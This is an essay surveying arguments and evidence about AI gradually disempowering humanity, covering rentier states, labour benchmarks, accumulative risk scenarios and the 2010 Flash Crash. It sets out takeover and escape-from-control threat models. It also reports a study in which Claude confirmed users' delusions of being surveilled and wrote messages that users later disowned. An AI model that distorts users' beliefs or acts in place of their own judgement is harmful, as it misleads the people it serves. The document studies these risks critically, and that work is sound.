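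A society that loses its bargaining power for nine years might have trouble getting it back, so even a temporary collapse in wages could have lasting political effects. But people can keep some leverage without doing most of the work. If only a few thousand engineers could repair the electricity grid, every company and ministry would need them. That would protect the engineers, but they might use their position only for their own benefit.

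The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving until people have little left to offer. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption of this and several other gradual scenarios. If progress stalled while institutions still needed people for essential work, people would keep some of their influence.

### What happens to those who refuse

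A company, a country or a community could decide to keep people in charge. The argument holds only if those that resist automation lose out to those that don't, until the resisters no longer matter. In the economy, that depends on how much human control slows a company down, a question Critch and Christiano left unsettled.

Countries can resist competitive pressure for longer than companies. A country can ban a product, tax it or pay for jobs that would otherwise disappear, and it doesn't go bankrupt because its neighbours grow faster. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could bring workers significant gains but would sacrifice a growing share of output. Resisting is most dangerous if the lost output also means lost military strength, since a much stronger neighbour could then impose its own arrangements.

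Displacement in culture can happen without force. A community could avoid machine-made entertainment and keep its own customs, as some religious communities have done with television, but only while the surrounding state and economy left it free to do so. Its children might also prefer the entertainment that everyone else watches.

The argument also assumes that the strongest countries never agree to slow down together, or agree too late. It can hold even if some people see the danger clearly, because they may still judge that resisting alone would only hurt them.

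### What makes a loss permanent

Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome an existential catastrophe because they think it could be effectively irreversible. A terrible century from which people recovered would not count as one. According to Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, such a catastrophe requires that humanity lose both meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. This could happen even if people remained numerous, healthy and rich.

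On this account, people have meaningful influence if they can, through suitable institutions, shape the goals that matter, challenge decisions and revise what AI systems are allowed to do, even if they don't supervise every decision. Relying on AI or temporarily handing it a task isn't enough to count as permanent disempowerment. Neither is failing to recover by some date, because people might still recover later. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain what would keep blocking every route to recovery.

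Sienicki and Sienicki suggest asking whether people could reverse the handover in practice, not just whether they have the legal right to. A government with full authority to shut down the AI systems in its hospitals might not dare to do so if nobody remembered how to run a hospital without them. Backup systems, rehearsals of the switch back to human operation, and staff who keep their skills would make the legal right more useful.

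The argument that the loss would be permanent is strongest where its cause persists. Workers and soldiers have often won rights by refusing to work or fight. If they lost influence because AI could do everything they did, refusing would not win it back, and waiting wouldn't make them any more necessary. Automated policing could defeat a revolt, and people in a culture that no longer valued human control might never revolt. This explanation is plausible, but each part depends on AI replacing people almost completely. If a few people still owned or commanded the machines, they could also choose to share power again, so the argument needs a reason why they never would.

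Sienicki and Sienicki also separate permanent losses that follow a catastrophe from those that come without one. In simplified form,

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

where *Q* is the chance of avoiding permanent loss after a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, *Q* is 80%, and there is a 5% chance of gradual, permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe. The total is 2% plus 5%, or 7%. Better preparation for disasters might raise *Q* to 90%, but that would reduce the total only to 6%. These numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate the real ones. They do show why emergency plans that wait for a disaster could miss gradual disempowerment altogether.

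Institutions may adapt before any of this happens. Aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all developed rules and professional habits for managing their dangers, and the same could happen with AI. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that this is a good reason to be cautious about predicting catastrophe, but they note that institutions can improve and still fall behind. Gradual disempowerment would also make adaptation harder, because the institutions that need to adapt would be losing their reason to serve people.

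### The proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues first propose measuring the loss of human influence. Governments and researchers could track how much of the economy AI systems produce and control, how much of what people read and watch comes from AI, and how far officials rely on it to write and apply laws. They could also agree in advance on warning signs. Ordinary statistics would not be enough, because GDP would rise in almost every version of the scenario, and counting elections would not show whether officials could still change anything. Measurement alone wouldn't restore any influence, but without it people would find it hard to agree on when to act.

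Other remedies would limit AI's influence directly. Regulators could require human oversight of important decisions, keep AI systems out of some roles and restrict what they can own. Governments could tax AI revenues progressively and use the money to support people's participation in the economy. Social norms could favour human decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that such limits would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, and that any country adopting them alone could fall behind its rivals, so they would probably need international agreement. The tax could also make citizens more dependent on the state, as the basic income does.

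Other measures would make people more powerful instead of making AI weaker. Democratic decisions could become faster and more representative, and developers could be required to keep AI systems understandable to the people they affect. People might also have AI delegates that represent their interests and can keep up with the AI systems used by companies and governments. This would avoid some of the drawbacks of slowing everything down to human speed. But someone who can't follow what their delegate is negotiating has to trust it, so the quality of the delegate matters more than the person's own judgement. And although delegates would help people express their wishes, they wouldn't give institutions any new reason to act on those wishes.

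Kulveit and colleagues think these measures will not be enough without research into ecosystem alignment, their term for keeping a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems in line with human values. Intent alignment alone would not achieve this. The research would have to draw on economics, political science and complex systems science as well as computer science.

"Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that work on prevention has barely begun. It identifies no concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and no convincing picture of how people could keep meaningful influence in a society full of highly capable AI. 80,000 Hours is also unsure which measures would help most, and for now it mainly recommends more research.

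## Gradual disempowerment: evidence and objections

No government yet relies mainly on machine labor, so nobody can observe how such a government would treat its citizens. The closest existing cases are governments that rely on oil revenue. Political scientists call their countries rentier states because most of their public money comes from selling a resource rather than taxing people's work. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states to support their claim that states serve their citizens partly because they need those citizens.

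### Governments that live on oil

A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and still pay supporters. Citizens then have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends, and less tax to withhold if it ignores them. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum keeps authoritarian governments in power longer, increases some types of corruption, and, under certain conditions, is associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, counted hundreds of studies on the subject since 2001.

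Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this research in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Earlier studies had mostly compared different countries over fairly short periods. Such comparisons could make oil look like the cause of autocracy when both autocracy and dependence on oil came from a third factor, such as weak courts that deterred other industries. Haber and Menaldo collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself at other times, which removes the effect of any trait of the country that never changes. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and in many of the tests they became more democratic. Haber and Menaldo also tracked 53 resource-reliant states over time and concluded that resources might have harmed only eight of them.

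Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the models on the same data and found that the result holds only until the 1970s. For most of the period since 1800, there was hardly any oil money to study. No country produced at least $100 worth of oil per person in a year before 1918. Only four did in 1949, and 49 did in 2006. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies also kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and the money began to reach rulers.

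Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. If only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers, the gap is fivefold. Similarly, most of the 53 states became more democratic, but countries without oil moved further and faster. Studying the 53 states without that comparison is like judging a drug only by the patients who took it, many of whom would have recovered anyway.

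Andersen and Ross make the stronger case, since they can reproduce the opposing result and explain where it comes from. Their explanation, that oil began to protect dictators when the government received the money instead of a foreign company, also matters for AI. A country that buys its AI services from abroad might more closely resemble an oil producer in 1950, because the profits would go elsewhere and the government would still depend on what it could tax at home. The comparison with rentier states fits best in the few countries that host the largest AI companies and can tax them.

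These studies test a narrower claim than Kulveit and colleagues make. They show that dictatorships with oil are less likely to become democracies, not that democracies with oil collapse. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. It saves much of the state's oil income in a public fund and still taxes its citizens' wages. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* likewise notes growing recognition that oil's effects vary considerably by type of country and by period. It also found little reason to fear that oil would push Russia deep into autocracy. Russia has since become far more autocratic, although that alone doesn't show that oil was the cause.

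Oil may be too mild a test in another respect, because every oil state still needs people as soldiers, police, doctors and builders. Norway needs nearly all its adults to work. AI could remove much more of that need than oil did, and no country's history shows what a government would do then.

### Work done by machines and influence lost by people

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This rise makes it much more plausible that AI could eventually do most desk work. A high score shows that clients could hire AI agents, but it doesn't show that they have. Clients also still decide what to commission and whether to accept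 the result.

Anthropic's figures for its own research come closer to showing actual displacement. Using ratings from its own models, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, while people supervised the work. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), an MIT study of more than 20 companies found that employees were also moving into supervisory roles.

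Whether such supervisors have lost influence depends on what happens when they disagree with the machine. Suppose AI drafts 95% of one town council's budget, and the councillors send a third of the drafts back with changes. In another council, AI drafts only the 20% that deals with long-term debt, but nobody on the council understands it well enough to change a line. Counting tasks would rank the first council as more displaced, but the second has lost more control. Sienicki and Sienicki, who score effective human influence from 0 to 1, make the related point that a single score doesn't show whose influence it measures or which decisions people can still contest.

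The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is a better guide than wages to whether the economy needs people. In Korinek and Suh's wage model, it has already dropped by a third when wages are near their peak, so it would give an earlier warning. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker unions or less competition between employers, so a small decline in one country would be weak evidence that the economy needs people less.

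Surveys of AI companionship offer a rough measure of disempowerment in culture. In November 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI has not replaced friends for most of them. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey can't show whether AI made them lonely or loneliness led them to AI.

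### What people let Claude decide

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, directly examines whether people give up their judgement. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues, two of whom also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025.

In their terms, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose a town is deciding whether to clear a forest for a development. An AI might convince a resident that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into putting economic needs above wildlife. Or a resident who is short of time might submit a comment that the AI wrote and that doesn't express what they think. Losing a skill doesn't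 by itself count as disempowerment. Someone who uses satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars can still see the world accurately and act on their values.

The study mostly measures a conversation's potential to have one of these effects, because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message.

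| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

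In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' stories that intelligence agencies were watching them, or wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word, over dozens of exchanges. Some users who sent such messages later wrote, "it wasn't me". Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

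The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, especially from around June. They could not tell why, but newer Claude models, changes in who left ratings, and changes in how willing people were to confide may all have contributed.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with disempowering potential. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, but were well below average when they had acted against their values, presumably because many of them regretted it. People can apparently learn from a message they regret sending, but they may not realize when they have been misled. These ratings support one claim in the gradual disempowerment argument, that people will choose what weakens them.

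Ratings like these can influence later models, because developers use human feedback in training. The researchers therefore tested a preference model, a program used in training to score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They had it pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. Training of this kind would not strongly encourage disempowering answers, but it would not fix the problem either.

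The study covers a single company's product, mostly over one week, and treats each conversation in isolation. Its figures for actual harm may be too low because they leave out users who regretted something later without telling Claude. But the rating model could also have overcounted rare problems. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. If it wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%.

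Someone who lets Claude write a love letter can still vote, strike or change jobs. The researchers describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than anything they measured. Their results are evidence about the habits that might lead to it.

### A simulation of failing institutions

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models how institutions might lose their judgement. In the model, AI systems direct officials' attention towards dramatic events, and each emergency takes money and experts away from long-term problems. With fewer experts, officials delegate more to AI and become less able to question it. Meanwhile, the systems keep pursuing the values that people built into them years before. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Giving people ways to contest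 decisions, and reserving some attention for important but less visible problems, delays this to 25 to 35 years but does not prevent it.

These dates come from equations, not from government records. A simpler example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on one assumption. Suppose capacity starts at 100 and the point of no return is 50. If capacity shrinks by 4% a year, it reaches 50 in about 17 years. Safeguards that halve the loss to 2% delay this to about 34 years. But if society also trains enough new experts to add 3 points every year, capacity never falls below 75, even with a 4% loss. Sahoo thinks governments will not find it worthwhile to rebuild lost expertise while they compete with efficient AI systems, and proposes constitutionally protected budgets to make them do it. If such budgets worked, the decline would no longer be inevitable.

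### Whether owning the machines is enough

Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could help a small group seize power, accepts that wages may disappear. But in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he argues that the income would then go to the machines' owners, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages, or competition among easily copied systems could push their pay down to the cost of running them. He also sees no reason why competition would make AI systems owners, since a person can let an AI invest their money unsupervised and still keep the proceeds.

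Beren Millidge answers with a historical example in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics in England and elsewhere. Factories and railways needed huge investments, so the aristocrats seemed very well placed to keep their power. Within one or two centuries they were minor players at best, even in countries that had no political revolution.

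Millidge thinks they failed partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, and partly because the fastest growth came from new companies that established investors found hard to buy into. Suppose a family owns 1% of an economy worth 100. The old industries double in value to 200, while new ones grow from nothing to 800. If the family owns none of the new ones, it is twice as rich, but its share of the economy has fallen from 1% to 0.2%. Investors also struggle to capture all the gains from something they don't understand, so some of the new wealth goes to the people who run it.

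Readers disputed the example. Some pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and one noted that some aristocrats became industrialists and profited greatly. Others replied that this is true only of the families that survived. Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles in the eighteenth century, and very few of their descendants live on rents.

The greater difficulty for Millidge's argument is that the aristocrats lost their position to other people. Industrialists kept their own profits, and workers had their own aims. One reader argued that loyal AI would be more like an industrial revolution in which aristocrats owned half the capital and half of all industrialists and workers were devoted to enriching them. Millidge's history shows that one group of humans can lose out to another, but for humans as a whole to lose out, AI systems would have to hold wealth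 themselves or manage it against its owners' wishes.

In an online discussion of the paper, a co-author said that the assumption about AI rights was likely to fail first, and that shareholders often have little idea what their companies are doing. A critic replied that those companies pay their shareholders anyway, and that rich people who want to fund art can do so.

Ownership also has to be secure. In remarks collected in *Dos Capital*, Oliver Habryka says property has not historically survived changes of this size. Davidson says property already depends entirely on the state, so it is unclear what AI would change. Defenders of the paper answer that people who lose their savings now can go back to work, but in a fully automated economy they would have nothing to fall back on.

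*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses a forecast, very different from Millidge's, in which everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, so every fortune grows at the same rate and today's inequality lasts indefinitely. Humans would still own the wealth, but not all humans would have a share, and Davidson agrees that his own argument points to a severe concentration of economic power. The ownership objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that every human would lose influence, but it should not make most people feel safe.

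### Taxes and votes

Voters could make up for unequal ownership by taxing AI. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that growth from AI would give governments more to tax, so they might collect more revenue without raising rates. Spending it on infrastructure and other public goods would help the economy grow further. Davidson thinks governments could easily take more than half of what AI systems earned.

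Existing taxes may not do this automatically. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that payroll taxes, which apply only to human workers, generally fund programmes that support workers, including pensions and healthcare. Automation would therefore reduce funding for these programmes just when more people needed help.

Where the profits go also matters. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country in which a foreign company runs the AI, charges local firms a tax-deductible licence fee, and books the profit abroad. In the long run, corporate tax collects almost nothing from those profits. A robot tax is easy to collect but falls on physical machines, where competition keeps profits low. A levy on the AI company's local revenue works much better, raising 3.7% of the country's output. This is useful but small compared with the 60% of output that American workers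 now receive.

Even a government that can collect the money may not want to share it, because a state that depends on AI revenue has fewer practical reasons to do so. The critic in the online discussion thought elections would supply a reason, since a politician could win with the message that "everyone is starving while we build gold statues in favor of AI gods". The paper's author had remarked that politicians already leave some harmful systems unchanged. That is true of many slow or hidden harms, but mass hunger is fast and visible. Elections therefore protect better against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but gradually stop mattering.

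People can also organise outside elections. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that the gradual scenarios are too technologically deterministic and include only feedback that makes matters worse. It points to the screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023, and suggests that highly skilled workers may organise more effectively than the textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812. It also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union's protections for workers, for example, may help it absorb job losses that would cause much more conflict elsewhere. Such differences are a serious problem for a prediction that all of humanity will lose influence. But strikes hurt employers only while employers need the strikers, so this kind of resistance would have to succeed fairly early.

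### Better government, and for whom

Davidson questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, because human leaders can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and AI that shared people's aims might govern better. He also argues that people would have time to respond to gradual disempowerment. They could watch it develop, study it with AI's help and correct it, whereas a coup might be over before anyone could stop it. 80,000 Hours lists a similar argument among the reasons not to treat the problem as pressing.

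Kulveit replied by asking whose aims a government's AI would share. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. He compared the first outcome to the British monarchy. The tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes.

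The comparison has a weakness, because kings lost power through force or the threat of it. As one reader noted, Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament. Later kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what might happen if they refused. If AI displaced human leaders in the same way, it would look much more like an ordinary takeover. Davidson also asks why officials would not see the change coming and give the AI different instructions, especially if honest AI advisers warned them. Kulveit thinks this overestimates how much control the nominal leaders of a large institution have, since the institution often controls them more than they control it.

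The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that humans were ever in control. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) he observes that an individual already has almost no bargaining power if the rest of society unites against them. Societies rarely unite in this way, and he expects AI systems in China and America to be just as unlikely to conspire with each other. He also thinks cheap copies of powerful models will spread ownership widely and preserve checks and balances.

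Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy, though, because each company or ministry could replace people for its own reasons. A lack of collusion also doesn't fully explain why individuals are safe today, since institutions still need people. Cowen's point about ownership is stronger, because many independent owners with capable AI could resist both governments and one another.

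Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A participant in the online discussion put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy at about 40%. The two estimates are compatible because the second includes concentration of power among a few humans. Much of the dispute is therefore about which humans would lose power, and less about whether most would.

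### What would count against the argument

Institutions serve people tolerably well today, but this is weak evidence against the argument because they still need people. Better evidence would come from places where that need has already fallen. Suppose some governments come to draw most of their revenue from AI companies. If they still held elections that changed policy, and cut support for people without jobs no more often than other governments did, that would be strong evidence against the claim that states look after people because they need them. Researchers could use the method that worked in studies of oil revenue, comparing each country before and after the money arrived, alongside countries that never received it.

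The argument would also fail at an earlier step if AI became able to do nearly everything in the Remote Labor Index while the labour share stayed near 60%. People would still be needed, whether because of remaining bottlenecks, laws that reserve jobs for them or a preference for human work. Researchers could also record how often boards and officials overrule their AI systems and what they lose by doing so. If companies regularly overruled their systems and still kept up with their rivals, that would be evidence that competition doesn't force people out of decisions.

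None of these tests is decisive unless someone first specifies how much replacement should produce the effect. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to agree on warning signs in advance. They could also specify signs of safety in advance, for example by naming the share of public revenue from AI at which they would expect a government to start neglecting its citizens. Otherwise, a defender of the hypothesis could answer any good result by saying that AI had not yet replaced enough people.

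## Accumulating harms and sudden cascades

In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence little by little, perhaps without any visible breakdown. Harm could also build up slowly and end in a sudden collapse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts this possibility with the older picture of a machine takeover. She calls a risk decisive if one abrupt event would cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and accumulative if many smaller disruptions would weaken society over time until a further shock caused a collapse from which it could not recover.

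AI researchers have usually discussed disinformation, surveillance and discrimination as social or ethical risks, and kept the word "existential" for AI takeovers. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about existential risk, said in 2023 that he did not think the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argues that social harms could add up to an existential one, much as greenhouse gas emissions together do damage that no single emission would.

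### Power stations with nothing to spare

On this account, the main damage is a loss of resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover. For example, a grid might have ten power stations that can each supply 100 units of electricity. If each supplies 80 and one breaks down, the other nine have to supply about 89 each, which they can do. But if demand grows until each station supplies 92, and one breaks down, the other nine have to supply about 102 each. They overload and shut down, and everyone loses power.

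Until the breakdown, the busier grid would have looked more successful, because it sold more electricity and the lights stayed on. An observer of the production web could watch people disappear from one company after another, while an observer of the grid would see rising sales and then a blackout. The size of the shock also explains very little, since the same breakdown is harmless at 80 units and disastrous at 92.

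Kasirzadeh applies this kind of reasoning, known as systems analysis, to society as a whole. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads through connections, and grows as one failure causes others. Past some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. She doesn't try to work out where society's thresholds lie.

### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040. By then AI assistants and internet-connected devices are everywhere, and five kinds of harm have been growing for years.

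| Harm | What has happened by 2040 | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | AI systems tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as people respond | Public debate and agreement on basic facts |
| Insecurity | Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids; small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens | Infrastructure, public health and people's ability to tell real messages from fake ones |
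| Surveillance and loss of trust | Democracies as well as dictatorships watch people constantly | Trust in government and willingness to speak freely |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth | Household incomes, markets and trade |
| Rights infringement | Opaque AI systems single people out for scrutiny and unfair treatment | Privacy, equal treatment and political dissent |

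These harms reinforce one another through the economy, politics and the armed forces. When governments watch people more closely, people resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Companies oppose the taxes that would pay for a basic income, so people who lose their jobs get little help. The world economy has split into two blocs, one led by the United States and the other centred on China. Both use automated sanctions and digital blockades as weapons, and their rivalry also affects which military uses of AI they develop.

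Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Automated trading had already made financial markets unstable, and now they collapse. People riot, and years of fabricated news make it harder to restore order. AI errors that used to be minor start to disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

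In a healthier society, the same attack might have caused only a terrible week, because engineers would have restarted the power stations, other countries would have sent help, and most people would have believed official announcements about where to find food. No AI system in the story seeks power over humanity or reaches into every part of society. But people cause much of the damage on purpose, including through the attack that sets off the collapse, so better defences against misuse would remove some of the danger even if competition stayed as fierce.

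Some of these harms already exist on a small scale. Kasirzadeh cites the Greek government's phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians, Polish spying on civil society groups, and a drug discovery company that investigated whether AI could help design poisons similar to the nerve agent VX. These cases make the individual harms believable, but they don't show that the harms would combine as they do in the story. Kasirzadeh gives no probability that they will.

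Past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or permanently losing its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and that COVID-19 quickly turned from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. This explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Societies also recovered from the pandemic, partly because scientists and manufacturers in different countries could work together. Her scenario therefore makes a better case for a global catastrophe than for a permanent one, and she allows for a weaker reading on which the accumulated risk is catastrophic but not existential. The scenario also lacks the corrective feedback that *Why do we need social singularity?* calls for.

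One proposal is a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Power engineers can measure a grid's spare capacity, but nobody has an equally good measure of how much distrust a country can bear before its people stop cooperating in an emergency.

### A malfunction that starts a war

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow popularised the term "tightly coupled" for systems in which each step follows closely on the last, with little slack and little time to intervene. Trouble spreads quickly in such systems. A late delivery hardly matters to a supermarket that keeps two weeks of food in a warehouse, but if lorries arrive just as the shelves empty, one closed road can leave customers without bread by the evening.

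Critch suggests in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that tight coupling tends to lead to more tight coupling, because people often patch the problems it causes by adding more. For example, a factory that moves too fast for human inspectors may install automatic ones, whose mistakes then spread just as fast.

His story of a "flash war" is an extreme case of tight coupling. Two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, each hoping to deter an attack. In one version, both set their systems to respond to any apparent attack by destroying the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened, and the resulting war kills everyone.

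In the other version, people launch the weapons, and their governments have publicly ordered them to retaliate if the detection system reports an attack. The system malfunctions, they believe its false report and follow their orders, and everyone dies again.

More reliable detectors would make both versions less likely, so it is fair to call the war an accident. But a false alarm can kill everyone only because the two countries have answered one enormous threat with another. Critch therefore includes both the accident and the structure in his explanation. Slower wars leave more time to make peace, but he thinks they could also end in extinction if both sides kept building robots to kill each other's citizens.

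The second version is less certain to happen than the first because people can doubt a machine's output. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve more than a handful of missiles, and he correctly reported a false alarm. But deterrence works only if the enemy expects retaliation, so governments have a reason to choose officers who will obey and to leave them little room to question a warning. Keeping a person in the loop helps if that person has the time, information and permission to say no.

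### Wall Street on 6 May 2010

Nobody has observed a flash war, but automated systems did set off a very fast cascade on the US stock market on 6 May 2010. It began with E-mini futures, contracts that investors use to bet on the S&P 500 index of large American companies or to protect against a fall in it. Investors had been nervous about European debt all day. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it already owned.

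The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than a few thousand, so they soon began to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts while reducing their holdings by only about 2,000.

This activity raised the trading volume without bringing in buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, a program with a 9% target raises its sales from 900 a minute to 1,800. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) describes a loop in which selling raised the volume and the higher volume led to faster selling. The firm sold its contracts in 20 minutes, but it had once taken more than five hours to sell as many when it used both people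 and programs that took account of price.

According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, longer-term investors sold about 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, while others like them bought about 50,000, leaving a gap of about 30,000. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that high-frequency traders and other short-term dealers together never held more than 6,000. Other traders, including arbitrageurs, had to absorb most of the rest. The arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

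By 2:45:28, buyers had orders in place for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number that morning. The price had just dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second, according to Duffy (2010), who testified to the US Senate for the futures exchange. An automatic safeguard then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no sales could go through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

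Many individual shares kept falling. The consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Traders who don't want to buy or sell sometimes post absurd prices, called stub quotes. As serious orders disappeared, only stub quotes remained for some shares. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. By shortly after 3:00, most prices were back to normal.

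### The argument over the cause

The federal regulators of futures and shares, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together. That September, their staff reported that a large automated sale in an already nervous market had triggered it. They also warned that interactions between automated programs can quickly drive out buyers, and that heavy trading doesn't prove that buyers are plentiful (reprinted in Misunderstood Finance, 2010). In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) summed up the findings as "no one culprit".

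Fortune (2016) notes that many people criticised this account and that the futures exchange contested it. In 2015 the US government also accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near Heathrow Airport, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year (Fortune, *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud*, 2016). A judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention, after prosecutors asked for leniency because he had helped them identify other cheats.

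His guilty plea doesn't settle what caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same title, examined every order recorded in the E-mini market, millisecond by millisecond. They found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices. They judged it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash, and found the official explanation consistent with the data. They couldn't rule out that some trading programs had reacted to his orders, because nobody outside the firms knew how those programs worked.

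Another paper with that title, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, points to a breakdown in trading between markets. Arbitrageurs normally buy where someone is selling heavily and resell elsewhere. If they stop, a large seller can reach only the buyers in one market (Menkveld 2017). In support, INSEAD Knowledge reports that prices for the same shares stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash.

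Arbitrage spread the fall in prices from futures to shares, but it also let sellers find buyers in other markets, and the crash may have become severe when that link failed. Kasirzadeh's argument from interconnection does not account for this, since the connections that spread a crisis can also bring help.

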